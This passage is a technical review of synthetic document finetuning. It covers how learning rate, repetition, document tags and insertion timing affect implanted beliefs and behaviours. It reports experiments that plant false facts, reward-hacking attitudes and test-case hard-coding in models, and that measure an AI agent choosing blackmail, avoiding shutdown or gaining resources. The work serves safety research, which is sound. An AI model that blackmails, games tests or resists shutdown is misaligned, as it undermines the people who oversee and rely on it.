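Nutter and colleagues conclude that lower rates reduce the damage but also weaken expression of the behaviour. Their figures support this, but the lowest rate looks better than they suggest, because it left mathematics intact and still produced about three quarters of the average increase in behaviour at the main setting. As the rate rose from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $7 \times 10^{-6}$, the behaviour score hardly changed while the mathematics score fell from 87 to 13. Each lower rate has only one run, and the two runs at the main setting differ by 6.5 points on behaviour, so it is uncertain exactly how much lower rates weaken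 expression.

The model trained at the lowest learning rate was also closer than the main model to the reference model, which Nutter and colleagues mid-trained before post-training. The reference model scored 46 on behaviour and 92 on mathematics. This is a reason to include a run with a low learning rate in any study of where a disposition comes from.

The collapse may be unusually severe because this assistant had received so little post-training. Its instruction tuning lasted 246 updates, with a learning rate that peaked at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and then decayed. The SDF run then made 4,999 updates at a constant rate of twice that peak. Summed over updates, its learning rate was about 80 times that of the instruction tuning, so it could easily have undone what the model learned there. But even at $2 \times 10^{-6}$ the sum was 16 times larger, so the sum alone does not predict damage.

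Nutter and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the number of passes for an adapter on the official Qwen3-14B assistant, using a different AuditBench behaviour. The behaviour score in this test uses a different scale, and separation is between real and made-up entities.

| Training | Behaviour score | Separation | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched assistant | about 5 | 87 | 58 to 60 |
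| $5 \times 10^{-6}$, one pass | 38 | 38 | 56 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$, half a pass | 51 | 35 | 56 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$, one pass | 50 | 34 | 56 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$, two passes | 79 | 33 | 53 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$, four passes | 92 | 37 | 49 |
| $10^{-4}$, one pass | 76 | 39 | 52 |

Larger weight changes strengthened the behaviour and lowered the science score. Separation stayed between 33 and 39 points across a 20-fold range of learning rates, and it varied by about as much when the model was retrained at the usual setting with different random seeds. A lower rate can therefore protect abilities such as mathematics without preventing reality drift.

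The likely reason is that the drift reaches its full size early, since it was as large after half a pass as after four. Belief in the implanted entities was also near its ceiling, at about 93%, at the lowest rate tested, so lower rates might still reduce both the drift and the belief. In the grafted versions of these models, which drifted much less, the settings did matter. Separation fell from 82 points at the lowest rate to 72 at the highest, and from 77 after one pass to 62 after four.

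### Repeated documents

In pretraining, a model trains on most documents about once. The corpora are so large that developers seldom need to repeat ordinary web pages, and they usually remove duplicates beforehand.

A second pass gives the model another chance to learn the exact wording as well as the claim. Suppose that document $i$ pushes the weights by $c + w_i$, where $c$ comes from the content that all the documents share and $w_i$ from its own wording. A run reads $T$ documents in total, made up of $N$ distinct documents read $k$ times each, so $T = Nk$. If the pushes stay constant, their sum is

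$$T c + k\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i.$$

The content term depends only on the length of the run. If the wording terms all have length $w$ and point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about $w\sqrt{kT}$. In a run of fixed length, reading each document 20 times makes this sum about 4.5 times larger than reading it once, and makes the push towards any one document's wording 20 times larger. Real pushes shrink as the model learns, but the calculation shows why repetition favours memorised text over shared content.

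Slocum and colleagues tested this tradeoff by fixing the number of updates at about 5,000 and reducing the number of distinct documents. A much smaller corpus worked about as well for the more plausible facts, but belief in the egregious falsehoods fell. For one of them, the share of open-ended answers that showed belief dropped from 80% with 40,000 distinct documents to 50% with 2,000, each of which the model saw about 20 times.

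Repeating documents instead of generating new ones saves little money in a small study. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per topic to generate 40,000 documents with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and estimated that GPT-4.1 nano would have cost $16.

The Apollo researchers ran a similar test, training for one, three, five or seven passes on a fixed budget of about 20.5 million tokens. A single pass used about 9,600 distinct documents, three used about 3,200, and seven used fewer than 1,400. In several of their experiments, three passes gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour, even though the documents were less varied than in a single pass.

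Slocum and colleagues saw no such benefit, but the two tests are hard to compare. The Apollo documents were about four times as long, so a single pass may have left more details unlearned. The Apollo researchers also wanted their models to use the facts in later tasks, while Slocum and colleagues measured belief. Three passes may be a good way to make a fact prominent, but prominence is one way SDF models differ from pretrained ones.

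### Repeated claims

Models learn facts in pretraining through many separate exposures. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new knowledge into the training of OLMo-7B and measured the probability the model gave to the relevant words after each update. That probability rose immediately after a batch containing the knowledge, then fell as training continued. The model learned the knowledge because these small gains built up faster than they were lost.

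The gains were largest on tests of memorisation, smaller when the test reworded the fact, and smallest when the model had to combine facts. This pattern held at every stage of OLMo-7B's pretraining that the researchers examined. An early checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter version behaved differently, which suggests that a model may need a certain amount of general training before it can learn facts reliably. Later work, such as Wei and colleagues' test of early insertions, has confirmed how much forgetting matters.

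An unmixed SDF run leaves almost no time for such forgetting, because every batch restates the claim. In one pass over 40,000 documents, the model trains on each document once but encounters the claim at least 40,000 times if every document states it. Slocum and colleagues' models typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before belief emerged, which meant thousands of exposures to the claim even though no document was repeated. A single pass reduces memorisation of wording, but bringing the number of exposures closer to pretraining levels requires fewer documents or fewer statements of the claim.

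If every document paraphrases the same source text, the documents also share its order of ideas, examples and emphasis. In the calculation above, these features become part of $c$, and the model learns them along with the fact.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by comparing corpora of 40,000 documents that ranged from only paraphrases of the universe context to documents from many different generation prompts. Variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved results on tests of whether the model applied the fact elsewhere. A researcher who relies on direct questions could therefore wrongly conclude that paraphrases are a good substitute for varied documents.

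### Signs of a bad setting

**Verbatim recall** suggests too many passes or too little variety. A researcher can test for it by holding back some documents from the same pipeline and comparing the model's loss on them with its loss on the training documents. If the loss is much lower on the training documents, the model has learned their wording. A more direct test is to give the model the opening of a training document and check whether it reproduces the rest. Neither test detects phrases that appear throughout the corpus, since the held-back documents contain them too.

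A model that leaves out stop tokens is losing the assistant's format. The Apollo researchers added stop tokens to the ends of their synthetic documents, but this was not enough to fix the problem. Counting run-on answers at several checkpoints would show whether further training makes the problem worse.

**Strong recall with no transfer** can mean that the documents are too similar, as in the paraphrase test, but it also occurred with varied documents in some of the Apollo researchers' evaluations. Raising the learning rate or adding passes may make the model act on the fact, but the experiment then no longer tests how the model behaves after ordinary exposure. Leaving out the web text has the same drawback.

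The Apollo researchers recommend running checks throughout training as well as at the end. In Nutter and colleagues' false-fact runs, belief levelled off after about a third of the training for most claims, but most of the damage had also occurred by then. At the checkpoints matched to the grafted models, the GPQA-Diamond score had already fallen from 62 to 37, so stopping there left it only about seven points above its final value of 30. Although these checkpoints came early, the learning rate was decaying, so 44% to 61% of the summed learning rate had already been applied.

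## Document tags, varied subjects and passing mentions

Mixing changes the data around the synthetic documents. Researchers can also change the documents themselves by labelling them, varying their subjects and style, or reducing the claim to a brief mention in a text about something else.

### How a document tag works

Slocum and colleagues put the same short marker before every synthetic document and leave the web pages unmarked. They also leave the marker out of the loss, so the loss for a synthetic document is

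$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid \text{tag}, x_{<t}).$$

The model learns to predict the document given the tag, but not the tag itself, because it might otherwise write the tag unprompted and continue with synthetic text.

Without tags, a model trained on a 1:1 mixture should assign substantial probability, at the start of any text, to that text being synthetic. If every synthetic document begins with a tag, an ideal predictor would rule this out from the first token of any untagged text. A real model only approximates this, but it probably explains why adding the tag reduced stray mentions further than mixing in web text alone.

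Papers differ on whether to use the masked tag. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses it, along with an equal share of web text, to train Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with being aligned. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* leaves the tag out.

### What the tag costs

Nutter and colleagues tested the tag on Qwen3-14B with four AuditBench behaviours. When they applied ordinary SDF to the finished assistant, the tag lowered average belief in fictional entities from 51.7% to 25.7%, and in made-up ones from 58.8% to 27.7%. Expression of the target behaviour fell by 12.8 points out of 100.

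They say the tag largely removes reality drift, which seems too generous. Averaged over the four behaviours, the tag raised the separation between real and made-up entities from about 31 points to 60, compared with 87 in the untouched model, so about half of the drift remained. The linear probe results look better, with a separation of 10 points without the tag, 23 with it and 30 in the untouched model.

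The tagged models also expressed the behaviour less, so some of the improvement could come from a weaker implant. Nutter and colleagues multiplied the tagged adapter's weight change by 1.5 to restore expression, then ran the tests again.

| Behaviour | Expression, no tag | Expression, tag | Expression, tag at 1.5 | Belief in made-up entities, no tag | Belief, tag | Belief, tag at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
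| Contextual optimism | 40.5 | 12.4 | 21.1 | 55.1 | 18.8 | 49.4 |
| Animal welfare | 77.2 | 67.8 | 82.8 | 66.6 | 31.5 | 78.1 |
| Hard-coding test cases | 67.5 | 61.2 | 81.0 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 78.4 |
| Self-promotion | 60.5 | 53.2 | 82.8 | 53.1 | 21.1 | 75.7 |

At the higher strength, most of the tag's benefit disappeared. For contextual optimism, belief in made-up entities almost returned to its untagged level, while expression reached only about half of its untagged level. For the other three behaviours, expression exceeded the untagged level, so the comparison is not matched. A rough correction is to interpolate linearly between the two tagged results to the point where expression equals that of the untagged model. This puts belief in made-up entities at about 61%, 52% and 35% for the three behaviours, compared with 67%, 61% and 53% without the tag. On this estimate, a little over a third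 of the tag's benefit remains after matching expression. The estimate is uncertain because running an adapter above the strength it was trained at also causes damage. Instruction following, for example, fell by 8 to 15 points between the two strengths.

### Whether the tag only hides the content

Natural documents have no tag. They carry signs of their origin, such as a site's layout or a newspaper's house style, but no single sign appears in all the documents that support a particular claim and only in those. A pretrained model therefore has to learn from the subject matter when the claim is relevant, whereas a model trained on tagged documents can learn to use the claim only in tagged text.

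Models trained with the tag still treated PRISM-4 and the other target entities as real, with belief averaging 92%, compared with 95% without the tag. The tag did reduce how much the models acted on what they had read, by between 6 points for hard-coding test cases and 28 for contextual optimism.

A weak result in a tagged run is therefore hard to interpret. Documents about contextual optimism may have little influence on behaviour, or the model may have learned the behaviour and confined it to tagged text. Running the same tests with the tag in the prompt would help to distinguish the two, since the behaviour should appear in the second case.

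*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses prompt-conditioned SDF, which puts a false fact in a masked field of the system prompt before each document about that fact. The researchers trained the main model, based on Qwen3-8B, on documents about 1,025 facts, then tested it by placing new facts in the field.

On questions that depend indirectly on the fact, the model performed almost as well as ordinary SDF models trained on that fact alone, except on events after the knowledge cutoff. It abandoned facts more readily than those models when challenged, for example when a user asked whether it was sure and then claimed that authoritative references state the opposite. It also sometimes named the field as its source, which ordinary SDF would not encourage. Reinforcement learning against naming the source made the model more resistant to challenges, but still less resistant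 than ordinary SDF models.

The weakness did not show up in the model's activations. The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". The count was about as low for a false fact in the field as for a true one.

This is only indirect evidence about document tags. The model had never trained on the facts in these tests and had only one sentence in its prompt to rely on, while a tagged SDF model has trained on thousands of documents about its claim. The weaker belief may come from that difference rather than from the conditioning.

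At a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-5}$, the model believed a false fact only when the field contained it. At two and four times that rate, it believed the fact even without the field. How well a condition confines the content therefore depends on other training settings, such as the learning rate, and two tagged runs may differ greatly in how much of the content stays hidden.

### Several subjects in one corpus

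If a corpus covers many unrelated claims, a model that leans towards one of them whatever the context will have a higher loss on documents about the others. Documents about each claim therefore have some of the same effect on the other claims as generic text has in a mixed run.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* generated 10,280 false facts across 31 domains, from astronomy to video games. It aimed for 500 documents per fact, combining eighteen document types with six registers, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact: stating it, assuming it as background, mentioning it in passing or elaborating on it. The main training set contains 1,025 facts, so each accounts for about 0.1% of the documents.

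That model kept most of the original model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones, while the single-fact SDF models lost it. Variety may have helped, but the masked field and the 29,280 chat examples in the training set may have helped too. Those examples included ordinary requests answered by the original model. A fairer test of variety would train one untagged model on 25 claims and 25 models on one claim each, using the same documents for each claim in both cases.

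Documents written by one language model tend to share names, phrasing and tone, even when their subjects vary. The researchers' final editing step probably makes them more alike, because it removes hedging and any allusion to the true version of the fact.

Repeated details are easier to fix. The team whose documents overused the name "Sarah Chen" changed the generation prompt to list names and phrases to avoid, and supplied randomly generated names to use instead. They also recommend reading about five documents before generating the rest, although a name that appears in a tenth of the documents could easily be missing from those five.

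Counting is more reliable. For each name or phrase $w$, a researcher can compare the share of synthetic documents that contain it with the share of web pages that do:

$$\text{excess}(w) = \log \frac{f_{\text{synthetic}}(w)}{f_{\text{web}}(w)}.$$

Terms that belong to the claim should score highly. Any other high-scoring term is an incidental pattern that the model will also learn.

### Mentioning the claim in passing

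Mentioning the claim once in a document about something else dilutes it within that document, just as adding unrelated documents dilutes it within a corpus. If a 500-token article has a 25-token mention, 95% of its tokens concern another subject, and pushing the model towards the claim regardless of context raises the loss on nearly all of them. The text before the mention also leads up to the claim, as it would in most natural text.

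The drawback is that passing mentions implant the claim more weakly. Slocum and colleagues found that direct reinforcement of the claim mattered a good deal for belief, and passing mentions supply little of it. In 40,000 such articles, only 1 million of the 20 million tokens would concern the claim. Belief began to emerge at about 1 million tokens in their experiments, but their documents addressed the claim directly.

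*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* offers some evidence on where and how a document should state its claim. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. The researchers first trained a teacher, usually a version of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, on documents that imitate pretraining text and present one animal as widely loved. A student model then wrote continuations of passages from the Pile, Pythia's pretraining corpus, and was trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on those continuations. The researchers removed passages and continuations that mentioned the animal.

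Students acquired the preference anyway, so the teacher's training must have changed its predictions on text that never mentions the animal. The student's preference is therefore a rough measure of leakage. A more direct sign is that words related to the animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. The original rate was presumably tiny, but the increase shows that imitating pretraining genres did not stop the animal from affecting predictions on unrelated text.

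When the researchers rebuilt the corpus for one animal, the bear, the placement and wording of the preference affected how much of it teachers passed on. Teachers whose documents stated the preference at the start were about as biased as those whose documents stated it at the end, but passed on much less of it. First-person statements gave the teacher a stronger preference than third-person ones but reduced transfer. Two corpora can therefore implant a preference equally strongly but differ greatly in how much it affects unrelated text.

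Putting claims at the start of documents may bias a model toward the subject mainly in its opening words. This experiment would miss a bias confined to the opening, because the students began writing only after the first 64 tokens of each passage, so it is too early to conclude that claims belong at the start. Minder and colleagues measured activation traces at the first five token positions, where that bias should be strongest. Moving the claim to the start may only move the artifact to text that the student never trains on. Spreading mentions over many positions avoids tying the claim to one place, but checking whether this reduces the total bias requires both kinds of measurement.

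### Whether models treat machine-written text as a separate source

The documents are still machine-written after all these changes. If a model can detect that, it might learn to treat them as a distinct source and believe them less than natural text, or in a different way.

Models can learn to trust some sources more than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about the aliases and on definitions of who each alias stood for. Each definition included one of two random strings, which acted as its source. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

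In a second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, all of them correct. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition carried the reliable string, even though its training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it grew with model size. However, when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a string it had never seen before than on those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this result.

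A document tag is much like these strings, because it marks every document from one source. Mixing in web text could also make machine-written style easier to recognise, because the model trains on both kinds of text and predicts better if it can tell them apart. But recognising the synthetic documents would not by itself teach the model to disbelieve them. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, other training examples contradicted the unreliable source, whereas random web pages seldom mention the implanted claim.

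The danger is greater when a researcher adds documents that dispute the claim, which a realistic treatment of a contested subject requires. If language models write all the supporting documents and people write all the opposing ones, style becomes a cue to which side is right. Generating both sides with the same pipeline would avoid this. The prompt-conditioned experiment similarly included documents about true facts so that the masked field would not come to signal a falsehood.

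*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an openly speculative post, warns about adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining. The author argues that capable models will recognise these documents as fabricated, partly because nothing else in the corpus refers to them. A model that later reasons about its own training might then see itself as a child whose parents hid the truth from it, and come to distrust its developers. The author would rather developers state the principles they want a model to follow than try to change its picture of the world.

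One commenter replied that no empirical evidence supports this, and that a model with a good starting disposition seems less likely to resent its training than a neutral one. The commenter added that developers could simply tell the model the stories are synthetic, and cited the finding by Slocum and colleagues that the apparent reliability of a document's source hardly affects belief. The author answered that models already represent egregious falsehoods differently from genuine knowledge, and that larger models with a more coherent picture of the world might also represent synthetic documents about AI differently. The author added that alignment pretraining uses billions of synthetic tokens, far more than the roughly 20 million in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

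A second commenter doubted that the model could draw the conclusion, because it would have to either understand its situation during pretraining or recall the documents in detail later. By then it would have trained on synthetic text for many other purposes, with no obvious reason to single out these documents. The author replied that the base model could store real and synthetic documents differently without understanding why, and that the assistant could use this difference once post-training had given it a personality.

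The reliability finding is weaker evidence here than the first commenter suggests. Slocum and colleagues varied which institutions the documents cited, but a language model wrote every version, so any general tendency to give machine-written text less weight would have affected them all equally. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is more relevant, since their model learned recent events about as well from synthetic documents as from real news. But it covers only events that were plausible to the model, and no run included both kinds of document. A stricter test would teach half of a set of invented claims through human-written documents and half through synthetic ones in the same run, then repeat the run with the halves swapped.

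## Late insertion compared with documents spread through pretraining

Mixing, dilution, lower learning rates and document tags all adjust a training run that happens after the model has learned nearly everything else. Few models have been trained on the documents earlier and then post-trained, because this is expensive, and no experiment so far has varied only the timing. The available results suggest that late insertion usually produces effects in the same direction as earlier exposure, but often larger ones, and it can't show how post-training would have changed them.

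### The same subject at three points in training

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. They had a language model write 4,174 scenarios in which an AI must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help it avoid shutdown, gain resources or protect its goals. For 2,671 of these, other models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The AI takes the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in another. The remaining 1,503 scenarios had no documents written for them.

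The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. Some models saw the synthetic documents throughout both stages and others only during mid-training. A third group saw them after mid-training, in an extra run of 1 billion tokens that was half synthetic documents and half replayed mid-training data. All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the scenarios that had documents, measured after post-training with no system prompt.

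| Documents inserted | Synthetic tokens | Share while present | Aligned documents: base model | Aligned documents: after post-training | Misaligned documents: base model | Misaligned documents: after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 44.7 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | about 1% | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | about 1% | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
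| Final run only | 0.5 billion | 50% | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Late insertion affected the base models more than insertion throughout training, despite using a tenth of the synthetic text. The difference is clearest for the misaligned documents. On scenarios the documents covered, models chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time after late insertion and 50.8% after insertion throughout training. Guessing would give 50%, so the lower rate could reflect indecision as much as a learned inclination, but the higher rate is a clear preference. On scenarios without documents, late insertion raised the rate to 68%, while insertion throughout training left it at 40%, about the same as in the baseline. A researcher with only the late run would conclude that stories about misaligned AI have a large and general effect on base models.

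Post-training changed this ordering. The model that saw aligned documents throughout kept about 61% of its original advantage over the baseline, compared with 45% for the final run and 28% for mid-training. However, the final-run model still ended within two points of the model that saw them throughout. In a parallel set of models trained on a corpus with most natural text about AI removed, the final run did better than insertion throughout (11.9% against 15.6%), although the order reversed under all three system prompts tested. Each condition has only one training run, so gaps of a few points are hard to interpret.

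Inserting misaligned documents late had the opposite effect to spreading them through pretraining. After post-training, the model that had read them throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline, while both late versions made more. The same pattern held on the scenarios without documents and under every system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They did not test this, and the misalignment rate of the model that read the documents throughout had already fallen substantially in the first 2,000 updates of mid-training, before post-training began, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Mid-training also added many multiple-choice questions, the format used in the test, so some of the fall may come from learning how to answer them.

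How much survived also depended on the measure and on the later training. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on tests of personality traits such as narcissism. But training on a further 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions left the rates of misaligned choices roughly the same as after post-training. Further training on unrelated tasks therefore does not necessarily erase what a model learned from documents about AI.

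### A constitution at 120 billion parameters

In *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), Cho and colleagues mid-trained Nemotron Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, on a 1:1 mixture of generic text and documents based on a constitution, a written statement of the values an assistant should hold. This stage used about 1 billion tokens, much like the final run in the smaller experiment. They trained a control model on only the generic text.

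Nutter and colleagues later tested the released checkpoints on a scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail someone. They also tested a graft, made by adding the weight change from training on the constitutional documents to the post-trained control. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in blackmail. The figures before instruction tuning come from Cho and colleagues.

| Stage | Control | Mid-trained on the constitution | Graft |
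|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 19 | 0 | not tested |
| After instruction tuning | 37 | 31.5 | 1.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 32.5 | 0.2 |

Most of the protection disappeared during instruction tuning. The remaining difference of 5.5 points could be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 12 points, treating the 400 samples per model as independent. After reinforcement learning the difference grew to 12.5 points, with an interval of about 6 to 19, so some of the effect probably survived. The difference grew because the control became worse while the mid-trained model hardly changed.

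The other alignment tests showed less benefit. After instruction tuning, the mid-trained model averaged 94 on three of them and the control averaged 93. When a user pressed the models to abandon an aligned position, the mid-trained model stayed aligned in 86.2% of cases, compared with 90.0% for the control.

The order of the documents further complicates the comparison. Nutter and colleagues tested the version trained on the constitutional documents as a planned curriculum, and the documents also contained explicit reasoning about how to act. The control had neither the curriculum nor the reasoning, so the difference in blackmail combines the effects of the documents' content, reasoning and order. Comparing this model with one trained on the same documents in shuffled order would isolate the effect of order.

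### Why the better result is a worse imitation

The graft was a poor predictor of what the documents do when a developer puts them into mid-training. It almost eliminated blackmail, reducing it by about 36 points after instruction tuning, whereas putting the documents into mid-training reduced it by 5.5 points.

The reason becomes clear if we write out both models' weights. Let $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ be the model mid-trained on the constitution, $\theta_{\text{ctrl}}$ the control before post-training, and a superscript "post" the same model afterwards. Then

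$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{ctrl}}^{\text{post}} + (\theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta_{\text{ctrl}}) = \theta_{\text{mix}} + \left(\theta_{\text{ctrl}}^{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{ctrl}}\right),$$

$$\theta_{\text{mid-trained}} = \theta_{\text{mix}}^{\text{post}} = \theta_{\text{mix}} + \left(\theta_{\text{mix}}^{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{mix}}\right).$$

Both models contain everything learned in mid-training and differ only in the change made by post-training. When the mid-trained model is post-trained directly, that change depends on what the model has already learned. The graft instead uses the change from a model that was never trained on the documents, so it leaves out this dependence, which a study of pretraining exposure needs to measure.

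The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the Qwen3-14B experiment with documents about animal welfare. The control scored 29 on the target behaviour, the graft 72 and the mid-trained model 46. After post-training, the mid-trained model showed about 40% of the graft's increase over the control. A full production post-training run might have left less.

Ordinary SDF on the finished assistant also overshot, with a score of 66. It also made the model refuse 47% of harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, compared with 7% for the mid-trained model and 5% for the control. Nutter and colleagues lacked the compute to run ordinary SDF at 120 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether it would overshoot there too. They present the graft as a way to see the direction of a dataset's effect before adding the dataset to mid-training, and these results support that use.

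### Insertion from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a separate project from the work on activation traces, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying only the timing. They inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Each comment reacts to the preceding text in the first person, as an assistant with the values of a written constitution would. The comments make up about 0.55% of the training text.

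One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout pretraining. Another was trained on them only in the final phase, when the learning rate was falling. The second model processed the annotated documents again, but the loss covered only the comments, so across pretraining the loss covered exactly the same tokens for both models. Both then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers that expressed the same values in the same style.

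On moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, the early model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late one. The late model did no better than a model that had never seen the comments. The early model also scored about 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. But the late model was at least as good as the early one at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

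The advantage of early insertion was smaller in a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, at about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the harder constitution questions. If the advantage does grow with scale, small experiments will underestimate how much timing matters. It is hard to conclude more from only two scales, which differ in both model size and training length.

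Timing may not explain all of the gap. The late model saw the comments packed more closely together and, unlike the early model, had no loss on the documents while it was learning the comments. The missing document loss could matter. In a smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues removed the loss on harmful documents but kept it on the comments, and the model's constitution score fell close to that of an untreated model. That experiment is only loosely comparable, because the late model had already learned those documents earlier in pretraining.

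These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose late documents worked well even on scenarios that no documents had been written for. This may be because their documents described AIs facing much the same kinds of risk as the test scenarios. When they instead used fictional stories about virtuous AIs in mid-training, misaligned choices fell much less. Late insertion may be enough to teach behaviour close to what the documents describe, as with jailbreaks in the persona experiment, but may fail when the model has to apply the underlying values in new situations. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two projects also used different model sizes and kinds of text.

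### What later training can build on

The persona experiment also provides the best evidence that content learned early can change what a model gets from post-training. Minder and colleagues compared their usual post-training answers, which matched the persona, with ordinary answers to the same prompts. Switching from ordinary to matched answers improved the early model's choices on the dilemmas much more than the untreated model's. The switch helped the late model about as little as the untreated one.

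Another test removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. An untreated model then never cited the missing article, while the early model still cited it at 21% of the usual rate, averaged over five articles. Post-training on the other articles evidently led the early model to use something it had read only in pretraining. The test did not include the late model, so it doesn't show whether late insertion would have the same effect.

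Post-training strengthened what the documents had taught these models, but it removed most of the documents' effect at 120 billion parameters and reversed the effect of Tice and colleagues' misaligned documents. A researcher therefore can't correct a late SDF result by assuming that post-training would have reduced it by some fixed fraction. The correction could be upward or downward, depending on what the post-training data contains.

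Training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened even the early model's values, though it stayed ahead of the other models. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training reversed most of the loss. The same chemistry training raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early insertion gave no clear protection against this.

### Separating timing from amount

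The experiments differ in what they hold fixed, which limits how much of each result we can attribute to timing.

| Comparison | Same synthetic text? | Same share while present? | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout against mid-training | No, 5.5 billion against 0.5 billion tokens | Yes, about 1% | the longer exposure includes the shorter one |
| Tice and colleagues, mid-training against final run | Yes | No, about 1% against 50% | about 12,000 updates against 240 |
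| Tice and colleagues, throughout against final run | No | No | length and recency of exposure |
| Persona experiment, throughout against final phase | Yes | No, but equal over the whole run | learning rate, and loss on the surrounding documents |
| Qwen3-14B, mid-trained against ordinary SDF | Yes | No, 50% against 100% | whether post-training follows |
| Qwen3-14B and Nemotron, mid-trained against graft | Yes | Yes | which model the post-training acted on |

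Only the comparison with the graft holds both the documents and their share fixed. It is good evidence that post-training matters, but it doesn't vary when the model is trained on the documents, so it can't show whether spreading them through pretraining differs from adding them at the end of it.

Late insertion most reliably reproduces the direction of an effect in a base model. In Tice and colleagues' base models, every late run moved the model in the same direction as insertion throughout pretraining. Late insertion reproduces the size of an effect less reliably. Compared with insertion throughout, its effect was only slightly larger for aligned documents but about four to five times as large for misaligned ones. A null result from late insertion can also be misleading. The late persona model showed no improvement on the dilemmas, so a researcher who had trained only that model would have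 concluded that the comments had no effect on dilemma performance.

One more pretraining run could separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount in Tice and colleagues' experiment. It would spread the 500 million synthetic tokens from mid-training over all 550 billion tokens, so that they made up about 0.09% of the total. Tice and colleagues estimate that training such a model costs about $35,000.

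A cheaper experiment would test late SDF directly. Tice and colleagues inserted all their documents before post-training, but they have released their models, documents and test questions, so another team could train the post-trained baseline on the misaligned documents, with and without mixing, dilution and a lower learning rate. The model that read those documents throughout pretraining ended at 26.9% misaligned choices, below the baseline's 34.9%. An adjustment that only weakens the implant should move the late model back towards 34.9%, but not below it. A fall to around 27% would therefore be much better evidence of resemblance to pretraining than a reduction in stray mentions.
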